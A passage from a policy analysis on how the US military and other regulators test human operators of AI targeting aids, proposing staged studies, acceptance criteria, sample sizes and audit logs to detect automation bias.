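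The manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. It covers Maven's image classifiers but not a language model that summarises their detections, even though an operator may see the classifiers' labels and the model's summary on the same screen.

The manual lists what testers must evaluate about people and the machine. The first column below gives five of these requirements. The other two columns illustrate how a program might respond and show how much the wording leaves open.

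| What testers must evaluate | An undemanding test | A more informative test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions | Ask operators whether the output made sense | Ask how many of 100 such alerts are right, then change the road |
| Confidence between the user and the system | Give operators a trust questionnaire | Compare how often they accept right and wrong advice |
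| Whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Freeze the screen once | Mix wrong labels with right ones and count the rejections |
| Usability | Collect satisfaction ratings | Measure how long it takes to open and use the thermal feed |
| Instructions for users | Check that the instructions are complete | Test operators who have had only those instructions |

This list also includes "workload," but there it means how much work the system can handle. A contractor could satisfy that item by showing that the classifier processes 10,000 images in a shift, even if the operators can check only a fraction of its alerts. Operator workload falls under a different paragraph, which calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators" to inform development. The manual does not specify which measures to use or how much workload is too much.

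The manual is more specific about testing the classifier. Testers must keep an independent set of data that the developers never see. The set has to represent real operations, include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also define what makes a test adequate, but both of the manual's examples concern the data, such as how closely they match the operational environment. Neither concerns the number of operators or the number of wrong recommendations each one sees. A planner could still use the independent data to test operators as well as the classifier, because any image the classifier mislabels can serve as a test case for operators.

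The manual gives accuracy, precision and recall as examples of metrics. Precision is the predictive value of an alert, and recall is the hit rate. Where launchers are rare, accuracy can be high even if most alerts are wrong, and a precision figure means little unless the report also gives the prevalence. The manual does not list calibration, but a program can add it.

The manual sets no numerical pass mark, which is defensible because a single number could hardly suit both a maintenance scheduler and a missile-defence system. It does provide for developers to retrain a model until it reaches the performance levels set in the program's requirements, but it has no similar provision for the model and its operators together.

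Every test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. A planner who wants better evidence can use that plan to specify comprehension tests, trials that include wrong recommendations, and an acceptance criterion. If the plan does not specify them, testers are unlikely to add them on the basis of the manual's general wording.

### Design rules and advice

Other Department of Defense instructions apply earlier, while engineers are still designing the system. They are part of human systems integration, the practice of designing equipment around the people who will use it. *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering of Defense Systems* (2023) requires the lead engineer to validate features and usability with end users, frequently and under defined operational conditions. *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) calls for developmental tests in which actual operators work through complete scenarios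 in a controlled setting. DoDI 5000.95 covers human systems integration as a whole, and the operational test manual refers to it for planning simulations.

These rules outline who should take part in tests but do not specify what the participants must achieve. End users could confirm at every stage that the "accept" button is easy to find without anyone checking whether they press it too often.

The most relevant official advice is in the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing. It describes testing of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust as critical to avoiding costly rework. Calibrated trust means relying on a system about as much as its performance justifies. A study can measure this by comparing how often operators accept right and wrong advice. The guidebook recommends this kind of study, which would best reveal automation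 bias, but the Pentagon does not explicitly require it.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that actual testing has tended to focus on the performance and reliability of the technical product rather than on how the product fits in with its operators.

Stronger rules have also met some resistance. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared Pentagon test policies with the practices of leading companies. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the policies for the acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted some of these practices, including user feedback throughout development. The department rejected only one of the 13 recommendations, which was for the Navy to formalise continuous input from end users in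 its test plans. The Navy replied that its policy already told programs to work with fleet operators and testers. That may be true, but a general duty to consult operators is easier to meet than a plan that specifies when and how they will take part.

### Pressure to move faster

These rules don't specify how much evidence is required, and senior officials have been pushing programs to field AI sooner. A January 2026 Pentagon memo called for an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the department's 2026 AI strategy as prioritising speed.

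The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the doctrine says that people now initiate actions, but it anticipates systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor them. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* adds that the doctrine cautions forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human control.

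An operator can do little with a warning of this kind, because it does not specify how much reliance is too much. Testers would also need to study different things if operators moved from initiating actions to monitoring them. An operator who has to stop a wrong action must notice it first, and people in the automation experiments described earlier noticed far fewer failures when the machine had been working steadily. Testers would learn little about monitoring from studies of operators who approve each target.

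Officials have already shortened approvals for systems that detect or destroy drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on these systems on 28 September 2026 and issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Under the September version, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Officials must use another service's test results where commanders face the same threat, and can grant interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. The memo also directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay.

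That last instruction is fair, since people can die while paperwork delays a useful system. Reusing test results makes sense for facts about the equipment, such as whether a radar interferes with a radio, but it is riskier for results about operators. Two bases may face the same model of enemy drone, but if one is near an airport and sees mostly harmless aircraft, a much larger share of its alerts will be wrong, and its operators will learn to treat them differently. A service could treat a large change in how common threats are, in staffing or in pace as a new use that needs a further, smaller test.

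One principle in the memo does favour operators. Delivering a system counts as success only if people can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training in place.

### Who is left to run the tests

Good operator studies need people who can design them, and the offices responsible are small. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which wrote the manual, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Three months later, the deputy secretary made the chief AI office, which issues test guidance for AI, report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The AI office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

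GAO examined part of that AI office in a report of 14 October 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete by April. A council meant to share good practice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, although officials had said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation.

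GAO also surveyed officials on 10 AI projects out of more than 300, including tools that identify targets. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the department's six responsible-AI tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. GAO's Alissa Czyz told KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

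Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. Six of the 10 teams had identified risks in operational use, which is not clearly bad news, because those teams had at least looked for risks. The other four may have safer systems or may have been less careful. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because the operational test manual requires a monitoring plan in every test strategy. Without one, nobody may notice that a classifier is being used on a new road where most of its alerts are wrong.

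The department has also been slow to identify its AI specialists. It told GAO in 2024 that it would label the relevant jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 if it had the money. By September 2025, it had reported no further progress.

### Britain, NATO and international commitments

The UK Ministry of Defence sets its policy on dependable AI in JSP 936, issued in 2024, and a separate standard, Defence Standard 00-251, covers human-factors integration. A defence standard normally binds a supplier through the contract that cites it, so whoever writes the contract can decide how much evidence about operators the supplier must provide. NATO's 2021 AI strategy adopted principles of responsible use, including explainability and reliability, which member states still have to turn into tests.

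The text that comes closest to addressing operator error is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and dozens of states have endorsed. It asks states to train the people who use or approve the use of military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limitations and can mitigate the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ask for proof that the training worked. Mandel's analysts became more consistent immediately after a short lesson, but nobody tested how they made decisions during a busy shift, so a training record is weak evidence that operators will resist wrong advice.

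UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have focused on weapons that engage targets without human intervention. Software that recommends a target to a person falls mostly outside that definition.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 separately requires legal reviews. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare. Even if it does, Article 36 does not require states to test operators. A reviewer could still ask for such a test, because it is hard to judge whether a system can be used lawfully without knowing how often its users misidentify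 targets.

### What medicine, nuclear power and aviation ask for

Civilian regulators have faced a similar problem for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks separately whether people can use a medical device safely and whether it helps them reach the right diagnosis.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 human factors guidance on the safe use of medical devices recommends that makers test at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. The tests concentrate on critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Testers watch what participants do and can question them about what they need to know. There is no passing error rate, but the maker has to analyse the mistakes and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A test of 15 people usually reveals common problems but often misses rare ones. A mistake that 10% of users make would appear at least once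 in about 79% of such tests, while one that 1% make would appear in only about 14%.

For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the FDA looks for reader studies, in which clinicians interpret cases with and without the software. Signal detection studies use a similar design. To keep the study manageable, makers often include a larger share of cases with disease than clinicians would normally see, so the study can miss the effects of rare targets that appeared in the mammography research.

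Nuclear regulation is a better model for a targeting cell. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses NUREG-0711, a guide last fully revised in 2012, to review how applicants have designed control rooms around their crews. In one stage, integrated system validation, crews of real operators handle normal operations and emergencies in a realistic simulator, sometimes with failed instruments or degraded displays. Evaluators measure how well the plant and crew perform, what the crew understands about the situation and how heavy its workload is. Applicants choose the criteria beforehand, and if a crew fails a pass-or-fail measure, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the design is acceptable.

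| | Department of Defense manual | FDA usability tests | FDA reader studies | NUREG-0711 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as crews |
| Comprehension test | Testers must evaluate interpretation, by any method | Yes, where safe use depends on knowledge | No | Indirectly, through awareness of the situation |
| Operator workload | Calls for assessments, names no measure | No general requirement | No general requirement | Yes |
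| Planted failures | Testers must evaluate reactions to unexpected behaviour | No general requirement | The software's ordinary errors on the test cases | Yes |
| Numerical pass mark | None | None | The maker sets a statistical goal | The applicant sets criteria in advance |

European aviation guidance is less settled. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a second version of its concept paper on machine learning, covering software that assists people and software that works with them in a team. The agency asks developers to explain outputs in a form that suits the user's task. This could help someone specify a display, but the paper is guidance for applicants and sets no general pass mark for people's decisions.

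Other fields therefore also lack a universal number. Nuclear applicants and makers of diagnostic software must commit to a standard before they see the results, and an outside regulator can refuse approval if they miss it. The Pentagon's test office can report that a system's operators performed badly, but other defence officials decide whether to field the system, and they may be under orders to field it quickly.

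A military service cannot apply the nuclear validation process unchanged to a targeting system. Developers may update a classifier every few weeks, while a control room may stay in use for decades, and an enemy, unlike a reactor, may change its behaviour to deceive operators. Repeating the full validation after every update would leave operators with old software. The service could reasonably keep full validation for new roles and major changes, and retest a small group of operators on known difficult cases after each minor update.

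## A programme of studies before military use

Under the Pentagon's rules, each program decides what its operators must achieve. The narrower search described earlier is one example of how a service could do this. Other intelligence has cut the traffic to 1,000 vehicles, 80 of them launchers. The classifier raises 118 alerts in a 12-hour shift, 72 of them right and 46 wrong, and one operator has time to give each alert a full three-minute check. The service could run seven studies before the classifier enters general use, starting with the cheapest.

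### Seven steps

| Step | Question | Participants | Stop if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task analysis | Who decides what, from which evidence, in how much time? | Six to ten serving operators and their supervisors | Operators have no means of finding the classifier's likely mistakes | Judgement, supported by case studies |
| 2. Calibration check in the field | How often are alerts and scores right on this road? | Analysts who confirm the answers independently | There are more false alerts than the staff can check | Evidence |
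| 3. Comprehension test | Do operators know what the display means? | Operators who will use it | Too many misread it | Evidence, but the pass mark is a judgement |
| 4. Controlled experiment | Given enough time, do operators decide better with the aid than without it? | Operators who will use it | They do worse with it, or accept too much wrong advice | Evidence |
| 5. High-workload simulation | At what caseload do operators stop catching wrong advice? | A separate group for each caseload | They fail at the caseload the mission requires | Mixed evidence |
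| 6. Field exercise | Does the team stop a wrong target before approval? | Whole teams with their usual ranks | Wrong targets get through and nobody can correct the cause | Mostly judgement |
| 7. Limited use | Do the results hold in service? | One unit on one mission | An audit finds too many errors, or the approval expires | Mostly judgement |

Stopping means correcting the fault and repeating the step, or abandoning the mission for this system if nobody can correct it.

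In the task analysis, researchers watch operators work and record which sources the operators open, how long an unhurried check takes and which of the classifier's mistakes each source could reveal. If no source would reveal a good decoy, the service should find another sensor before it tests anyone. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, gives a medical example of what can go wrong without this step. A program for detecting diabetic eye disease was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons researchers discovered only in the field.

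Task analysis can also show that people do not work as their instructions assume. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three experts to check an AI program's marks for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Operators may also check alerts selectively, regardless of their instructions, so the later tests should allow for this.

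The calibration check measures the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of alerts that are correct, separately for day, night and bad weather. About 366 confirmed alerts would be enough to estimate the share that are correct, expected to be 61%, to within five percentage points. The classifier raises that many alerts in just over three shifts, but confirming what each vehicle was will take longer.

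For the comprehension test, operators use the real display and answer the kinds of question described earlier, then take a second version five weeks later.

The controlled experiment follows the signal detection design described earlier, and also measures how often operators accept right and wrong advice. The narrower search makes false alerts easier to study because they make up 39% of its alerts. An operator will meet 20 of them while checking about 51 alerts, which takes 2.6 hours, so testers need not plant any. Missed launchers are harder to study because only eight of the 882 vehicles without an alert are launchers. Testers will have to plant more, and planted errors distort the results.

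The high-workload simulation repeats the aided condition at several caseloads, for instance 118, 168 and 240 alerts per shift, while operators also handle radio calls and other duties. Testers also record workload ratings, missed calls and whether operators opened the thermal feed before accepting an alert. Only the caseload that the service wants to approve needs a full-sized group, because smaller groups can show roughly where performance begins to fall.

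The field exercise tests whole teams by introducing an error at the start of the chain. Few services can spare many teams for it. If ten teams each face one wrong target and none approves it, the true approval rate could still be as high as 26%. The exercise is therefore better at finding faults than at proving that a team is safe.

During limited use, a second team should confirm every accepted target from independent evidence before anyone strikes it. Operators should also work some shifts without the aid. Jatho and Kroll (2022) warn in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the US Naval Postgraduate School, that people who no longer do a task unaided become less able to catch the machine's mistakes.

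The steps are in this order because a bad display is cheaper to correct before an exercise than after it. This order also addresses a complaint from military researchers. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) note in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that testing with people traditionally happens late in development, when changes are difficult.

### Setting the acceptance criteria

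The criteria below are examples for the narrower search. The authority accountable for any mistakes should choose the actual numbers before testers see any results.

| Measure | Example criterion |
|---|---|
| Joint performance | Less total harm than unaided operators on equally hard cases |
| Wrong advice accepted | Under 10% |
| Correct advice rejected | Under 20% |
| Comprehension | More than 80% of operators can say how often an alert is right |
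| Time left for verification | A full three minutes for at least 95% of alerts, even in the busiest hour |

A limit on the share of wrong advice that operators accept is of little use unless testers also know how many false alerts to expect. Operators who accept 10% of wrong advice would approve almost five other vehicles as launchers per shift on the narrower search, and almost 50 on the full road, where there are 495 false alerts. To keep the number below five on the full road, operators could accept no more than 1% of wrong advice. Testers would need about 299 independent trials without a single acceptance to show that operators meet that limit.

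An operator could meet this limit by rejecting all advice, so the service also needs a limit on how much correct advice is rejected. With a d′ of 1.5 for telling correct advice from wrong, an operator who accepts only 5% of wrong advice will reject 56% of correct advice. Cutting that to 10% requires a d′ of about 2.9. Adding a second, independent source with a d′ of 2.5 would be enough, which is another reason to identify the sources before running the experiment.

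Operators can meet both limits and still do worse than they would without the aid. In the next table, missing a launcher counts as one unit of harm, and approving another vehicle as a launcher counts as ten. The results for unaided operators are invented.

| | Launchers missed | Other vehicles approved | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided operators | 32 | 2 | 52 |
| Classifier alone | 8 | 46 | 468 |
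| Aided operators who accept 5% of wrong advice and reject 10% of correct advice | 15 | 2.3 | 38 |
| Aided operators at the limits of 10% and 20% | 22 | 4.6 | 68 |

The operators in the last row do much better than the classifier alone but cause more harm than operators working without it. A service that compared them only with the classifier would approve a system that made its targeting worse. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims for human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and performing better with the AI than either the human or the AI could alone. Only the operators in the third row achieve the last aim.

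At least 26 of 27 operators would have to pass the comprehension test to show that more than 80% of similar operators would pass it. To assess verification, testers record how long each operator could spend on an alert before having to move on.

The system should have to meet every criterion, since a good comprehension score does not compensate for operators approving the wrong vehicles. But a good system could then easily fail by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 33% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance for each test to 95% raises the overall chance to 77%, but requires more operators in the studies.

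### How many operators to test

Take the criterion that operators accept under 10% of wrong advice, and suppose their true rate is 5%. Testers want no more than a 5% chance of passing a group whose true rate is 10%, and an 80% chance of passing this better group. If the trials are independent, the number they need is

n = [(z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where p₀ is the limit, p₁ is the true rate, and z_α and z_β are the values of the normal curve for the 5% and 80% chances. Here

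n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.218) / 0.05]² ≈ 184.

As noted earlier, decisions by one operator are not independent, so testing one person 500 times would reveal little about how other operators would decide. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to report a confirmed attack, and the system turned out to have mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC 30 years later, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*

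To allow for this, testers multiply the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of wrong recommendations each operator sees and ρ is the correlation between one operator's decisions. With 20 wrong recommendations each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The study then needs about 534 trials, or 27 operators. Those 27 operators will complete 540 trials, and they pass if they accept no more than 34 of the wrong recommendations, or about 6%.

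The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the plan | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 40 wrong recommendations each instead of 20 | 23 |
| 95% chance of passing instead of 80% | 43 |
| Correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 62 |
| True rate of 7% instead of 5% | 81 |

Doubling the session length reduces the number of operators needed by only four. With a correlation of 0.1, the study needs at least 19 operators, however many cases each one sees. A pilot study should therefore estimate the correlation before the service schedules operators for the main test.

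Helmer and colleagues expect most systems to get "tens of test participants" at best, which would allow 27 operators but perhaps not 81. A service that can find only 12 could keep the 10% limit, but operators with a true rate of 5% would then fail more often than they pass. Loosening the limit to 15% would let them pass about 93% of the time, but a pass would then be evidence only that the rate is below 15%. Reporting that 12 operators showed no significant problem would be misleading in either case.

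Testers also have to fix the number of operators in advance. If they keep adding operators until the result falls below the limit, a poor system will eventually pass by chance.

### Changes that require a new test

The National Academies recommend further tests with users after meaningful software changes or changes in the environment, but add that someone still has to define "meaningful". A military service could count a software change as meaningful if it goes beyond what the earlier studies covered.

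| Change | What it can alter | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Which mistakes reach the operator | Calibration and a small operator test, or the full experiment if the mistakes are of a new kind |
| Alert threshold | How many alerts there are and how many are right | Calibration and comprehension, and the workload simulation if alerts exceed the tested number |
| Display | What operators believe and what they check | Comprehension and the controlled experiment |
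| Mission, area, season or sensor | Prevalence and the appearance of vehicles | Calibration, then later steps if the results fall outside the tested range |
| Caseload or staffing | Time for each check | The workload simulation |

Changing the threshold can alter both the operator's workload and the share of alerts that are right, even though the classifier stays the same. On the narrower search, a lower threshold might raise the hit rate from 90% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. The number of alerts would rise from 118 to 168, exactly the limit worked out earlier for three-minute checks. The share of alerts that are right would fall from 61% to 45%, so the figure operators learned in training would be wrong.

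A more accurate model needs a new test too. Helmer and colleagues point out that a system whose AI is 95% reliable may be less reliable in use than one whose AI is 90% reliable, if people struggle to correct the more accurate AI's errors. Suppose operators never reject correct advice. If they catch 10% of the better model's errors, operators and model together will be right 95.5% of the time. If they catch 60% of the weaker model's errors, the figure will be 96%.

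Evidence can also become outdated without any declared change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) assesses how well 240 documented testing practices suit AI agents, which choose their own steps and tools. An agent that keeps notes from one watch to the next may behave differently a month later, even if its software version has not changed. The paper proposes that evidence should have defined expiry conditions and that someone should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Both measures would suit simpler systems too. Approval for the launcher classifier could lapse after six months, or earlier if the share of correct alerts leaves the tested range, and a named officer could have the authority to suspend it.

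### Logs that reveal deterioration

For every case, the log should record the versions of the model and display, the threshold, the score, the sources the operator opened, the time spent and the decision. Richard and colleagues also want a record of which recommendations operators reject and why. Developers could use a run of rejections marked "wrong sensor angle" to decide what to investigate.

The approval rate alone is a poor warning that operators have stopped checking, because it can also rise when the machine improves. In the narrower search, operators who accept 90% of correct alerts and 5% of wrong ones approve about 57% of all alerts. If they begin to accept 20% of the wrong ones, the approval rate rises only to about 63%, and a busier road could easily cause the same change.

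An audit shows the same decline more clearly. A separate team takes a random sample of accepted alerts and establishes what each vehicle was, using evidence the operator did not rely on. In this example, the share of accepted alerts that are wrong rises from about 3% to 12%. If the service investigates whenever at least eight of 100 audited acceptances are wrong, it will investigate about 2% of the time if nothing has changed, and more than nine times in ten if the decline has occurred. The audit should also include some rejected alerts and some vehicles without alerts, because otherwise it cannot find missed launchers.

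Other records can give an earlier warning. Shorter checks and less frequent use of the thermal feed suggest that operators are relying more on the label. A sudden change in the share of vehicles flagged or in the distribution of scores suggests that the road, the sensor or the enemy's behaviour has changed. Longer queues show that cases are arriving faster than the staff can handle them.

Richard and colleagues also describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and running it on a sample of live inputs to check whether the system in service has drifted from it. This would be most useful for a language model that stores information between shifts. A classifier with no memory will match its frozen copy until someone changes it, even if both now misclassify what is on the road.

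Someone has to read all this material. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct single outputs, people who look for patterns over weeks, and people who enforce the rules. An operator who sees one doubtful lorry at a time may never notice that doubtful lorries have become common. The National Academies recommend a repository where users can report unexpected behaviour, and a dedicated workforce to maintain AI systems much as mechanics maintain aircraft. In 2022 they found that the Pentagon had no system for regularly checking whether a model still suited current conditions.

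### Is the burden too great?

*Delay can lead to deaths.* Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that barriers in testing and evaluation are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not fixed by statute.

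Hegseth is right that delay is a risk, but a service can compare it with the risk of using a bad system. In the table of total harm, a good aid prevents 14 units of harm per shift and a poor one adds 16. Suppose a service can either use an aid untested for 365 shifts or spend the first 120 on testing that always reveals which kind it is. Testing first then causes less harm on average if the aid has more than about a 22% chance of being poor. A service that could recognise a poor aid within weeks of fielding it would have a better case for starting early.

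With four workstations, the controlled experiment could take a week, because each of the 27 operators needs about a day. Confirming what the vehicles were and assembling whole teams will take longer. The strategy from what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026) gave its priority projects six months to hold a first demonstration with users. The first four steps could probably fit into that time. For an urgent mission, a service could begin limited use after step four, provided a second team confirms every target.

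How urgently a system is needed also depends on the mission. A base under missile attack may be safer with a partly tested warning system than with none. Delay is more acceptable when staff review a list of fixed targets a day or two before the strike.

*Models change faster than trials can be completed.* According to Holland & Knight, a primary criterion for future purchases under the strategy is the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of public release. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a statement that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

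A service can keep up with new models if it approves a range of conditions instead of a single model. The first full study could vary the share of wrong alerts and the kinds of mistake the model makes. A later model that stays within the range studied would need only an automatic calibration check and a small operator test. A test with six operators, each given 20 wrong recommendations, would probably detect a rise from 5% to 25% in the share of wrong recommendations accepted, but would miss a rise to 10% more often than not. Small rises could accumulate over several updates, so the full study still has to be repeated at intervals. Replacing the old model is justified only if the new one is better at this task, and a later release date is not evidence that it is.

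The controlled experiment includes a group without the aid because unaided people also make mistakes. Even if the aid lowers the error rate, it can lead to more errors by speeding up the work. Analysts who approve 100 targets and get 10% wrong make 10 mistakes, while a faster team that approves 1,000 and gets 5% wrong makes 50. The aid may also repeat the same mistake more widely. Two analysts may disagree about an unfamiliar lorry, whereas one classifier can mislabel every lorry of that type across a theatre.

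Average accuracy also gives the operator little help with a particular case. Jatho and Kroll imagine a machine that is right 98% of the time and a trained person who is right 88% of the time on the same test. They ask whether an operator under fire would question the machine, and whether its better average means it is better in that situation.

The objection that laboratory results may not transfer is sound, as the eye-disease program shows. Helmer and colleagues add that there is not yet a validated way to simulate human-machine teams. The early steps are therefore better for rejecting or correcting a system than for approving it. If operators misread a display in a quiet room, they are unlikely to read it correctly in a crowded command post. Good laboratory results only justify going on to the next step. Failure in the laboratory is not always conclusive, because operators may do better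 with colleagues and familiar equipment. A service that suspects this can test it in a small exercise.

Anyone who objects to the cost of testing should also consider the money already spent on development. *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2022) argues that empirical evaluation is necessary for that investment to fulfil its promise.

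### Where existing proposals disagree

Most proposals from researchers would have testers treat the operator as part of the system. Jatho and Kroll call for testing people and machines together. Helmer and colleagues, who include researchers from British, American and Australian defence organisations, say the assumption that people will correct a machine's errors mostly goes untested. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Proposed Standard* (August 2025) would cover whether people notice and react properly when an AI is wrong, from early development through later changes. It would be industry guidance and would not cover legal compliance.

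People who support testing AI systems with human operators do not always support measuring the operators' performance. Helmer and colleagues presented their ideas at a 2024 conference on military AI in Seoul. About 80% of the audience worked outside testing. Most agreed that human-centred testing means evaluating how effective AI systems are with human operators, but more people disagreed than agreed that it means measuring human performance. Those who disagreed may have understood the statement differently, or disliked the idea of grading soldiers. But a military service has to measure what its operators do to learn how much wrong advice they accept.

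Researchers also differ on when to involve operators. Richard and colleagues leave operators' ability to supervise AI agents out of their assessment, partly because nobody can judge whether operators rely on a system properly until its own performance has a stable baseline. The National Academies want field research with users before and alongside the technical tests. These views are compatible for the launcher classifier, because researchers can study the operator's job before the model is ready. But if an agent keeps changing, waiting for a stable baseline could mean that operators never take part in a test.

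The National Academies also call for user testing before each software update, particularly if the update affects how people use the system. Richard and colleagues include plans that authorise a limited range of changes in advance. These plans are more practical for frequent updates, but they depend on knowing which changes affect operators, and the threshold example shows how easily someone could misjudge that. Either approach needs money and staff. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) examined testing in the US Air Force, and Federal News Network reported that the service would need sweeping changes to its test infrastructure to produce results that officials could trust.

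Humanitarian and human rights organisations focus first on the people a strike may kill. In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a human-centred approach that preserves human control and judgment where decisions could have serious consequences for people's lives. Human Rights Watch would limit speed and scale to what users can manage. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* also treats speed as a problem, but argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it after agreeing which judgments must remain human.

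The high-workload simulation can settle part of this dispute. If operators stop catching wrong advice at 168 alerts per shift, the service must slow the work, add staff or change the system. But no experiment can settle which judgments should remain human, because some people would object to letting software decide whether to kill even if it made fewer mistakes.

The proposals also differ on what to do when nobody can produce the evidence. Richard and colleagues would manage the remaining uncertainty through expiry conditions and a responsible owner. This approach seems reasonable for software that selects which images an analyst should look at first, since the analyst can still look at the others. The approach is much harder to defend for software that nominates people or buildings for attack, because a strike may happen long before the approval expires.
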